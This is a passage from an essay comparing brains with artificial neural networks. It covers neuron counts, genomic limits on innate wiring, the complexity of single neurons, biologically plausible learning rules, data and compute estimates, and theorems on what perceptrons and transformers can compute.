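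The result refuted the prediction in Herculano-Houzel's 2013 chapter that humans have the most neurons of any animal. She now holds that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognitive ability, provided the cerebellum has enough neurons to work with the cortex. This fits the great apes reasonably well, since the chimpanzee has an estimated 8 billion cortical neurons and the gorilla and orangutan about 9 billion. But she narrowed her hypothesis after seeing the result, so it needs to pass tests on animals that did not help to shape it.

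Whales could be a counterexample to the idea that cortical neuron number tracks intelligence across species. According to *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, earlier researchers found nearly twice as many neurons in the long-finned pilot whale as in humans. As with the elephant, this figure means little without knowing which part of the brain the neurons are in. If most of the whale's extra neurons are in the cortex, then either pilot whales are far more intelligent than people realize or cortical neuron number is a poor guide to intelligence across distantly related species.

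Some biologists think neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, part of a dispute about inferring the abilities of extinct animals, accepts a link between neuron counts and cognitive performance but finds it too noisy to predict behaviour. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions the picture of the cortex as an onboard computer that differs between species mainly in capacity and works apart from the senses and the body. Measuring intelligence is also a problem. Herculano-Houzel calls the superiority of monkeys over cows and horses "anecdotally evident", which is probably right but doesn't provide a score to plot against neuron counts.

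### What comparing species cannot show

Herculano-Houzel uses "scaled-up" to describe how much tissue a given number of neurons takes up, so her counts are compatible with substantial changes in the brain's structure and wiring. Muehlhauser asked her about an analysis by Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo, who found that overall brain size accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in brain structure among primates, and that particular systems, including the connections of the prefrontal cortex, had also expanded greatly in great apes and humans. She saw no conflict with her findings, because one region can grow relative to another while each keeps the primate ratio of neurons to mass.

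Some changes in the brain's wiring come with size itself. As a primate cortex gains neurons, the number that send fibres into the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows only as the total to the power 0.841. A cortex with ten times as many neurons therefore has about seven times as many long-range ones, and their share falls by nearly a third. Because a larger cortex is also more locally connected, nobody can tell from the counts whether the animal benefits from the additional neurons, the changed connections, or both.

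Childhood and culture vary with brain size too. Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and they learn from other people. Culture may even have helped supply the energy that a large brain needs. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that our lineage added since an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain use about 360 more. She favours the proposal that cooking made much of this increase possible, because cooked food is quicker to eat and provides more usable energy. If that is right, cooking, which is itself learned, contributed to the increase in neurons that is supposed to explain human learning.

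To isolate the effect of neuron number, an experimenter would have to give a gorilla another 50 billion neurons while keeping its wiring, upbringing and company the same. Nobody can do this with animals, although researchers can do something close to it with artificial networks. Comparisons between species do show that human intelligence doesn't require a new way of packing neurons, and that the step from ape to human involved only about a doubling of cortical neurons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability might rise much faster than neuron number, because neurons work in combination, or might jump at some threshold. Either possibility would fit the scaling claim, but she has no measurements to support them.

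### Whether the cortex repeats one design

An idea associated with the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle is that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, and that what each copy does depends on what it connects to. If this is right, seeing and reasoning may need much the same circuitry, and a larger brain can take on more by adding copies. This idea is more relevant to engineers than neuron counts are, because it concerns whether one learning system can serve many purposes.

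Several kinds of evidence support the idea that the human brain is largely an enlarged version of a common structure. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), points out that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, although each has its peculiarities. He also argues that evolution had little time to invent new machinery for language and reason, because the basic organisation of the cortex dates back about 100 million years and modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. He knows of no fundamental principle at work in the human brain that is absent from a mouse's. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* gives more recent evidence from cells. The human cortex has roughly 8 billion more neurons than those of other great apes, yet it has the same layers,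 and studies of gene activity found the same proportions of cell types in them. The review infers that evolution added more modules without enriching each one, although it also describes the human cortex as having more areas, and more varied ones.

The cortex's columns are not identical copies. In 1980 researchers reported about 147,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortex in a range of mammals, which suggested a standard module. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues instead found averages of about 123,000 in the squirrel monkey, 80,000 in humans and 11,000 in the elephant. Within the elephant's cortex, the number varied 1.7-fold from section to section. They conclude that evolution did not enlarge the cortex simply by adding identical columns.

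Areas within one brain also differ in structure. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, collects a century of findings on these differences. The primary visual cortex has a dense fourth layer, which receives detailed spatial information, while an area specialised for motion has thick fifth and sixth layers, which send signals over long distances. Anatomists have mapped such differences since Korbinian Brodmann's atlas of 1909, and current maps define the boundaries statistically across many brains. Seol infers that intelligence needs structurally different modules and that developers are wrong to use the transformer for everything.

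Seol's conclusion goes further than the anatomy supports. Someone could build an artificial network with wide layers in one part and narrow layers in another and still train every weight by the same rule. Differences in layers and cell numbers are therefore evidence against identical circuits, but they don't rule out a common way of learning. Similar wiring also doesn't prove that two areas compute the same thing. Seol describes how engineers cut a picture into 196 square patches and feed them to a transformer as if they were words, and do much the same with sound. He denies that this reveals anything about cognition, and he may be right about brains. But for builders it is direct evidence that one design can handle several senses, whereas the uniform cortex only gave them a reason to expect this.

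### How much the genome can specify

Even a uniform cortex could owe its abilities to wiring set by evolution. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. When researchers gave pups of one species to foster mothers of another, the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents, which learning from the foster mother cannot explain.

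Zador also explains why evolution would favour innate behaviour. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to better adult performance, typically because the world changes too fast for evolution to keep up. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit is.

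He then calculates whether a genome could hold the wiring of a human brain.

1. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
3. Naming the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹. This takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits.
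4. A full list of connections therefore needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too large for the genome, which Zador rounds up to a million. Using 86 billion neurons instead of 10¹¹ makes little difference. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so by the same method its list takes only about 58,000 bits. Its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

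Zador concludes that a mammal's genome must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of connections. The calculation assumes that the connections follow no pattern, since a pattern would allow a shorter description. For example, a single rule can describe a network of any size in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. The argument therefore limits how much arbitrary detail can be innate, but it does not show that little is innate. The deer mice show that a fairly specific behaviour can be innate despite this limit.

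Zador regards this limit, which he calls the genomic bottleneck, as useful because rules that have to be short tend to be general, which makes them more likely to work in new circumstances and in several parts of the brain. A later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, develops the idea as an algorithm in which a small "genome" generates the weights of a much larger network. An outer loop represents evolution and an inner loop represents learning. The results suggest that the bottleneck favours simple circuits that the network can reuse. On this account, the bottleneck is a reason to expect a repetitive cortex, so innate structure and common design can be compatible explanations.

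### Whether evolution supplied knowledge or a way to learn

A defender of learning networks can accept all this and reply that evolution gave humans mostly learning rules and rough wiring. Zador's own examples partly support this reply. A rat forms a map of its surroundings the first time it leaves the nest, using cells that each respond to a particular place. The tendency to form maps is innate, but the rat has to learn each map, because the cells take on new places whenever it enters a new environment. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see one, but they still have to learn individual faces. Zador suspects that language works similarly, with an inherited scaffold and a learned vocabulary and grammar.

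The reply is strongest for the abilities people usually mean by human intelligence, since nobody inherits algebra or law. It is weaker for movement and basic perception, where many animals are competent almost from birth. Innate wiring rules can also be extremely hard to find, even if they are short. Zador estimates that evolution tested its rules on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years.

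For this reason, Zador thinks it is misleading to compare training an artificial network with a childhood. Training that starts from arbitrary weights has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for it as supervised learning. This answers a common objection to the learning claim, that a network must be on the wrong track if it needs far more examples than a child, because the child also benefits from evolution. But for the same reason, optimists can't take encouragement from how quickly children learn.

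In August 2019, Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and that enlarging them seemed unlikely to close even the gap with a mouse. He concluded that a machine able to do what people do would need the brain's design principles. GPT-3 appeared nine months later, and language models have since made his claim about language out of date without becoming noticeably more like a cortex. His other examples, such as building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher, depend on the sensory and motor skills that evolution had longest to refine. Success with text doesn't show that larger networks could do these things.

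### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even if intelligence lies in the wiring, a map of a finished brain may not be enough for researchers to copy it and skip both evolution and learning. Biologists have had a complete map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but Seol notes that the map alone has never fully explained how the worm turns sensation into behaviour.

Seol compares this with an experiment that Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published in 2017 on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II. Enthusiasts had already mapped and simulated the chip's roughly 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study the simulated chip while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. In a brain, this might have looked like the discovery of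 a "Donkey Kong neuron", but those transistors did generic work that only one of the games needed. None of the methods identified the chip's functional parts, such as its arithmetic unit.

Seol uses the experiment to show that a wiring diagram does not explain a computation. The experiment also shows that copying a chip does not require such an explanation, because the simulated chip ran the games correctly. The diagram was enough to make the copy because engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves. A map of which neurons connect to which leaves out how strong each connection is, how each neuron responds to its inputs, and how experience changes both. Anyone copying a brain has to measure or guess these properties, and training an artificial network also involves choosing some version of them.

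## How trained networks differ from brains in units, learning, data and computation

Step 4 of the argument from the brain claims that artificial neural networks share the features that make brains intelligent. Nobody knows for certain which features those are, but researchers can compare the two on the obvious candidates: what a single unit does, how learning changes the connections, how much experience the learner gets, and how much computation it performs. A larger network or longer training would make up for some differences, so a difference defeats step 4 only if no feasible increase in size or training would be enough.

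### What one neuron can compute

An artificial unit combines its inputs only as a weighted sum. A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where the inputs affect one another before they reach the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate one such neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a rat's pyramidal cell, a large branching neuron. They sent random patterns of electrical pulses, or spikes, into the model's synapses (its incoming connections), recorded when it fired, and trained artificial networks to predict the firing to the nearest millisecond.

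One hidden unit was enough for a network to imitate a textbook neuron that only sums its inputs, but imitating the pyramidal cell took seven hidden layers with 128 channels each. That larger network scored 0.991 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the size at 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

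Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors. The current they pass depends on the voltage around them, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours are active. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units imitated the simplified model just as well.

They called their result an upper bound because there might be a smaller network that their training had failed to find. Others did find smaller ones. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the original network's performance nearly levels off at four layers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000 parameters, compared with about ten million in the original network. Their design keeps a small set of internal values that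 fade over time, much as a neuron's voltage does. The original network had no such memory and had to work from a stretch of past inputs at every millisecond, so much of its size probably came from an unsuitable design rather than the difficulty of the task.

Real neurons are still far more capable than artificial units. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments in which calcium channels let a dendrite detect that exactly one of two inputs is active, the task that Papert's small network was slow to learn. Human neurons may be more complex than those of rats. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at every depth tested, artificial networks imitated a human neuron less accurately than a rat neuron. A human neuron could also produce about 25 separate local spikes in its dendrites at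 once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. Because the study compared humans with rats and not with apes, it doesn't show that human intelligence depends on a new kind of neuron.

These results do little to weaken Sutskever's argument. If imitating a neuron takes four to seven layers, his ten-layer network becomes one of 40 to 70 layers, and GPT-3 already had 96. Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that learning could change only the first layer of a neuron's equivalent network, where the synapses are. The other layers, which describe what that type of cell does, would stay fixed. They act as a complicated activation function that an engineer could reuse for every neuron of that type.

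Synapses are a better match for an artificial network's weights when comparing stored knowledge. Zador's figure of 10¹⁴ connections is about 570 times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. An individual synapse may not hold much more information than a weight does. Gros (2025) notes in *From generative AI to the brain* that synapses seem to have a limited number of distinct strengths, although researchers dispute how many. Gros also notes that new chips run networks whose weights take only 16 values.

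### Why backpropagation looks implausible in a brain

In the horse-and-fish network, hidden unit A's share of the error depended on the weight of its connection to the output, which a computer can look up. In a brain, the error would have to return along a different connection, and that connection's strength would have to keep matching the forward one's as learning changed it. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) lists this as one of the two most serious objections to backpropagation as an account of the brain. The other is that backpropagation sends errors backwards without affecting the units' activity, whereas known feedback connections in the brain change the activity of the neurons they reach. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026)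 adds that backpropagation's forward and backward passes have to happen at separate times.

Matching return weights are less necessary than they seem. In feedback alignment, the error returns through fixed random weights. Suppose the return weight to hidden unit B is 0.2, although B's forward weight is −0.5. With the same output error of 0.8, B's share is now 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, where backpropagation gave −0.4, so B's incoming weight moves in the wrong direction. But this change makes B more active when the output is too low, and B's forward weight then rises faster, because the change in that weight is proportional to B's activation. The forward weight thus moves towards the sign of the return weight, and as the two come to agree, the random return signals become useful.

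Feedback alignment still needs a separate channel for errors. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) discusses how the cortex might do without one. In the kind of scheme it considers, feedback connections push hidden neurons towards activity that would have produced a better answer. Each synapse then changes according to the difference between its neuron's activity before and after the push. This difference serves as the error, and the synapse can use it without information about weights elsewhere in the brain.

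Target propagation is one version of this idea. The return connections learn to run each layer's computation in reverse, so that they can start from the correct answer and estimate what the layer below should have produced. This avoids the need for matching weights, but the estimates can be poor. If a network sorts pictures into ten categories, the return connections can produce only ten different targets from the category label alone, even though two pictures of dogs may need different corrections.

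### How brain-like rules perform on larger tasks

Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation on three sets of images. To keep the networks brain-like, they gave up weight sharing, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. On handwritten digits and on small colour pictures in ten categories, some of the rules came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, networks trained with feedback alignment misclassified 93% of the test images, and those trained with target propagation misclassified between 98% and 99%. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong. Backpropagation got 71% wrong in the same kind of network and 64% with weight sharing restored.

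The researchers warned that better tuning or more suitable architectures might close the gap. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) appeared four months later, cited their paper and reached the opposite conclusion. The ImageNet failure therefore can't be generalized from the particular rules and networks tested to every rule a brain might use.

More recent rules do better, although deep networks remain difficult to train. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (Lin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through fixed random weights, so the layers can learn in parallel. But a hidden unit's effect on the output depends on what the later layers are doing at that moment, which fixed return weights cannot reflect. Lin and colleagues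 therefore gave each hidden layer a small helper network that learns to predict the right answer from that layer's activity. The helper shows which changes in the layer would improve the prediction, and the layer uses this information in place of the backpropagated error.

The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred categories. The deepest network, ResNet-32, was divided into four or sixteen blocks that learn in parallel.

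| Network | Backpropagation | Fixed random feedback | Helper networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, four layers | 51.4% | 36.0% | 47.9% |
| AlexNet | 61.3% | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-32, four blocks | 68.0% | 27.2% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-32, sixteen blocks | 68.0% | 15.2% | 50.5% |

Training with the helpers works as well as backpropagation on AlexNet but is 13 to 18 percentage points worse on ResNet-32. It also brings back part of the original problem, because each helper has two layers of weights and its formulas for learning and feedback use those weights in reverse. This requires the matching of forward and backward weights that a brain supposedly cannot do. The method therefore still uses backpropagation, but only within small local networks.

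*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of a learning rule that uses only the activity at each synapse. The rule was competitive on ten categories of small pictures, but its performance dropped sharply on a 200-category version of ImageNet. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that network architectures have become very diverse, while the largest trained systems all still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to hardware, because current chips are built for the large, dense batches of arithmetic that suit backpropagation and run scattered local updates inefficiently. A brain-like rule might therefore perform worse than backpropagation on today's chips even if the rule itself is good.

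Bartunov and colleagues argue that the brain must have a powerful, general-purpose way of learning, because people master complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution. If so, the rules that fail on ImageNet are probably poor models of the brain, or leave out something that works alongside the brain's learning rule. The failure of these rules is not evidence against artificial networks, which can use backpropagation whether or not a brain could. The difference would weaken step 4 if the brain's rule could do something important that backpropagation cannot, such as learning from far fewer examples.

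### How much language a child and a model receive

GPT-3 was trained on over 2,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of thirteen, assuming the child hears 20,000 words a day, or about 95 million in total. The amount of text used to train GPT-3 can be estimated from its size and training computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections. Dividing 3 × 10²³ operations by 6 × 175 billion gives about 290 billion tokens, or some 210 billion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Developers have since used more than ten trillion tokens to train a single model. At the same ratio, ten trillion tokens is nearly 80,000 times the child's total.

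These ratios overstate the difference in learning ability, because the child and the model learn different things. A thirteen-year-old knows one or two languages and a modest stock of facts, while the model's training text also covers contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. The child also sees and handles the things people talk about, can ask questions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. But even a much smaller ratio would leave the child far ahead at learning language, since GPT-3 could not have held a conversation like a thirteen-year-old's after training on only its first 95 million words.

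For builders, this inefficiency matters most where text is scarce. A model can make up for slow learning with more examples if people have written them down. They have done so for programming, but mostly not for subjects such as the habits of one small company. The inefficiency is therefore a weak objection to the representation claim but a stronger one to the scaling claim, because scaling requires a supply of data that grows with the network.

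Gros applies the same relation to brains. He says that the computation needed to train artificial networks grows with the square of the number of parameters. If a normal human brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would then need four times as long, or 60 years, and would lag behind the normal brain for most of that time. He hypothesizes, without measurements, that this might help explain why evolution did not produce larger human brains. The 60-year figure looks too high even on his own assumptions, because the square applies to total computation, and a brain with twice as many connections also does about twice as much computation every second. The training time would therefore double to 30 years, which would still be a serious disadvantage for an animal.

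### How much computation each uses

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith gave a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for matching the human brain, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation on a computer. Over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3's training used about a third of that. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about 500 times the 32-year total for the brain.

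The number for the brain is extremely uncertain, and the single-neuron experiments show roughly how uncertain. The 8,000-parameter imitation of a neuron by Spieler and colleagues needs about two operations per parameter every millisecond, or 8,000 × 2 × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP per second. Replacing each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex with this imitation would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The table includes the same calculation for the 9.2-million-parameter network by Beniaguev and colleagues.

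| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second | Over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| Every cortical neuron as in Spieler and colleagues | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | about half |
| Every cortical neuron as in Beniaguev and colleagues | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 × 10²⁹ | about 600 times more |

The two larger figures are probably higher than intelligence requires. They assume that every cortical neuron is a large pyramidal cell and that the timing of every spike must be reproduced, though much of this detail may not matter to the result. But they leave out the rest of the brain and the computation needed to change the synapses. Totals based on two networks that imitate the same simulated neuron can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

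The answer matters for the scaling claim because, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the largest artificial networks have already used far more computation than a person does in growing up. Whatever they still cannot do must then have another cause, such as their data, their architecture or a less efficient way of learning. Someone who trusts the last row of the table can reply that no one has yet trained a network with as much computation as a human life involves.

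Researchers also disagree about whether to count evolution. Zador holds that training has to do evolution's work too, which would make a single lifetime too low a standard. If evolution tested a quadrillion animals, and each used a millionth of the computation in Carlsmith's estimate for a human lifetime, the total would be 10³³ FLOP, or two million times the computation used to train Grok 4.

But evolution's total includes all the computation that animals did in finding food and avoiding predators, and selection used very little of it. Each generation passed on a genome of less than a gigabyte, whose contents depended on which animals reproduced. Much of the search also went into limbs, livers and immune systems. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 also leaves out the decades of experiments that led to backpropagation and the transformer. An engineer who starts with a good design needs only the equivalent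 of a lifetime's computation, while one who had to find the design by blind selection might need closer to evolution's total. Current developers are somewhere in between, and nobody has a good way to estimate where.

### Whether training makes networks more like brains

Artificial networks might arrive at solutions similar to the brain's despite all these differences. Researchers test this by giving a network and an animal the same sounds or pictures and checking whether activity inside the network predicts activity in the brain.

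*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* used networks trained to recognise speech, without any brain data, to predict the firing of neurons in squirrel monkeys. At most recording sites, the networks' best layers predicted firing better than a standard model based on the loudness of each frequency. At some sites, they accounted for nearly all of the explainable variance, the part of the response that is not random noise. A better network could not score noticeably higher at those sites, so measured similarity between networks and brains can stop rising because the recordings leave almost nothing more to predict.

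The results for early vision show the opposite. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* compared four learning rules, and an untrained network with random weights, on the same architecture and images. It measured how differently each network responded to the two images in every pair, did the same with a person's brain scans, and then measured how well the two sets of differences agreed. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, the untrained network agreed with the brain better than the one trained by backpropagation.

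*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that networks became less similar to early visual cortex as they learned from labelled pictures, under every learning rule tested. Backpropagation reduced the similarity most, and rules that rely on information local to each synapse preserved more of it.

An untrained network cannot recognise anything, so its high similarity score must come from its architecture, which processes small patches of an image much as early visual cortex does. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network and a brain work in the same way. A low score doesn't mean that a network works badly, since the visual cortex also supports tasks that naming objects does not require, such as guiding a hand or noticing movement. Training a network only to name objects does not make it keep the information those other tasks need.

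## What the theorems say networks can represent and learn

Mathematicians have proved theorems about what a given kind of network can compute and whether training can find the right weights, questions that comparing networks with brains cannot settle. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including networks nobody has built, so it can rule things out in a way that experiments cannot. But the assumptions are often far from the conditions under which people use networks, and people have read too much into several of the results.

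### What perceptrons cannot compute

The best-known results come from Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969). In a simple case, a single threshold unit, which switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, cannot detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the two patterns with one input on give sums of w₁ and w₂. Both must exceed the threshold, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed twice the threshold. The patterns with neither input on and with both on give sums of 0 and w₁ + w₂. Neither may exceed the threshold, so their total, which is also w₁ + w₂, may not exceed twice the threshold. No weights can meet both requirements.

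Adding two hidden units lets the network compute XOR. One switches on if at least one input is on (OR), the other only if both are on (AND), and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

| Inputs | OR | AND | OR minus AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With more inputs, the same task becomes parity, or detecting whether an odd number of inputs are on. Minsky and Papert's perceptrons had a layer of fixed detectors, each of which could compute any function of its inputs, and a single trainable threshold unit that combined the detectors' results. They proved that such a machine can compute the parity of *n* inputs only if at least one detector receives all *n*.

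The proof compares two totals. The first adds up the sums that reach the output unit for all patterns with an odd number of inputs on. The second does the same for the even patterns, of which there are equally many. If the machine is always right, the odd total must be larger. But suppose every detector ignores at least one input. Switching an input that a detector ignores turns an odd pattern into an even one without affecting the detector, so each detector contributes equally to both totals. The totals are then equal, and the machine must be wrong on at least one pattern. For 100 inputs, no number of detectors that each receive only 99 of them is enough.

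This was a serious result because the attraction of perceptrons was that they could combine many pieces of local evidence. Papert gives another example of their uneven performance. A small perceptron easily distinguishes triangles from squares, but telling whether a figure is one connected object takes a very large network. He also recalls that he and Minsky, despite long experience with these machines, sometimes needed years to prove or refute a single intuition about them. Confident intuitions about what much larger networks will do or can never do therefore deserve some suspicion.

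A network with a hidden layer can compute parity by extending the trick with OR and AND. For *n* inputs, it needs *n* hidden units. The first switches on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their outputs. With three inputs on, it computes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four, 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. This is consistent with Minsky and Papert's theorem, since every hidden unit receives all the inputs.

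### Small successes and the need for memory

By the time the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* appeared in 1988, researchers could train hidden layers. Minsky and Papert added an epilogue that questioned how much this would achieve. In a passage that Minsky (1990) quotes in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, they argued that the more closely a network's parts interact, the fewer things it can do at once. Two separate tasks need separate sets of units, and if each task splits into further tasks, the network soon has too few units for any of them.

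In 1990 Minsky complained that most connectionist publications showed a success on a small example without any analysis of how hard the problem was or whether the method would work on a larger version. He also warned that a network trained to recognise an isolated pattern may fail to recognise it in a larger scene, where it has to work out which features belong to which object. He expected uniform networks to stop improving beyond some size, but he had no estimate of that size and allowed that it might be "quite large enough for our purposes". His objection therefore gave researchers a reason to test larger networks without proving that those networks would fail.

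One of his objections was that a network that has to use the same units for successive steps of a task will overwrite its earlier results. He pointed out the easy remedy himself, which is to give the network somewhere to store them. For example, one bit of memory is enough for the OR-minus-AND network to compute parity when it reads the inputs one at a time. The memory starts at 0. At each step, the network receives the stored bit and the new input, and its output becomes the new stored bit. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory goes from 0 to 1, 1, 0 and finally 1, which is correct because three inputs, an odd number, are on.

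The same three units can compute the parity of a million inputs, although this takes a million steps. Minsky and Papert's theorem remains true, but it applies to machines that process all their inputs at once through a single layer of detectors, and a small change to that design removes the limit.

### What universal approximation guarantees

The theorem that connectionists cite most often is much more favourable to networks. Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved that networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators. In words, such a network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes over a limited range of inputs, provided it has enough hidden units. Landgrebe and Smith give a general version, which in slightly simplified form is as follows. For every continuous function *f*, every closed and bounded set *K* of inputs and every error ε > 0,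 there are a number of hidden units *k* and weights *A*, *b* and *C* such that

|*f*(*x*) − *C*·σ(*Ax* + *b*)| < ε for every *x* in *K*.

Here *A* holds the weights into the hidden units, *b* holds an adjustable offset for each hidden unit, and *C* holds the weights into the output. The activation function σ can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

For example, a network can approximate the square of a number between 0 and 1 using hidden units that replace negative sums with zero. With ten units, it can approximate the curve with ten connected straight segments. The first unit gives a slope of 0.1, and each later unit adds 0.2 to the slope, starting at inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The error never exceeds 0.0025. With a hundred units, the largest error falls to 0.000025.

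Above 1, the last piece of this network continues as a straight line, so its output is 2.9 instead of 4 for an input of 2, and 18.1 instead of 100 for an input of 10. The theorem gives no guarantee outside the range from 0 to 1, whatever the size of the network.

The theorem also gives no useful limit on the size of the network needed. Dividing the range of each input into ten parts, as in the example, produces 10²⁰ boxes for a function of twenty inputs, and a network that had to fit each box separately would be impossibly large. Other functions need much smaller networks. One hundred binary inputs have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, but 100 hidden units are enough to compute their parity because it depends only on how many inputs are on. Whether a network of feasible size could be intelligent therefore depends on how much structure intelligent behaviour has, which the theorem does not cover.

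Landgrebe and Smith raise two further objections. The first, which is correct and important, is that the theorem doesn't show that training on a limited set of examples will find the weights. The second is that the theorem requires a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, which they say human behaviour lacks because it is non-ergodic. But if a person's response depends on everything that happened before, the earlier events can be part of the input, as the earlier part of a conversation is for a language model. However, the theorem is less helpful here because it concerns inputs of a fixed length, and a conversation can go on indefinitely.

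### Transformers that answer at once and transformers that write out steps

A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers. GPT-3 applies the same 96 layers to a ten-word question as to a thousand-word one. If answering requires a chain of steps that each depend on the last, and the chain grows with the question, the network will eventually run out of layers unless it can take a shortcut. Parity has a shortcut, since a network can add up the inputs instead of going through them in order.

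Shortcuts are harder to find for other tasks. Suppose someone lines up five different cups, reads out a long list of swaps, and asks for the final order. Counting the swaps is not enough, because their order matters. One shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,000 swaps to about ten rounds, which a deep network might manage, but the number of rounds still grows with the list. Nobody knows even this kind of general shortcut for predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do after a given number of steps.

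The formal result assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and that the number of digits used to store each value grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Under these assumptions, a circuit of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can do everything the transformer does in one pass, and the number of units it needs grows only as a power of the input's length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, including the one with the cups, but nobody has proved this.

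The limit disappears if the transformer can write out intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next one. The written text then serves as memory, like the stored bit in the parity machine. For the cups, the model writes down the order after each swap, so it only has to carry out one swap at a time. The same method works for any computer program, because each step changes only a small part of the computer's memory. The transformer can write down the change and later use attention to find the latest value of whatever it needs. With enough written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do any calculation that an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time.

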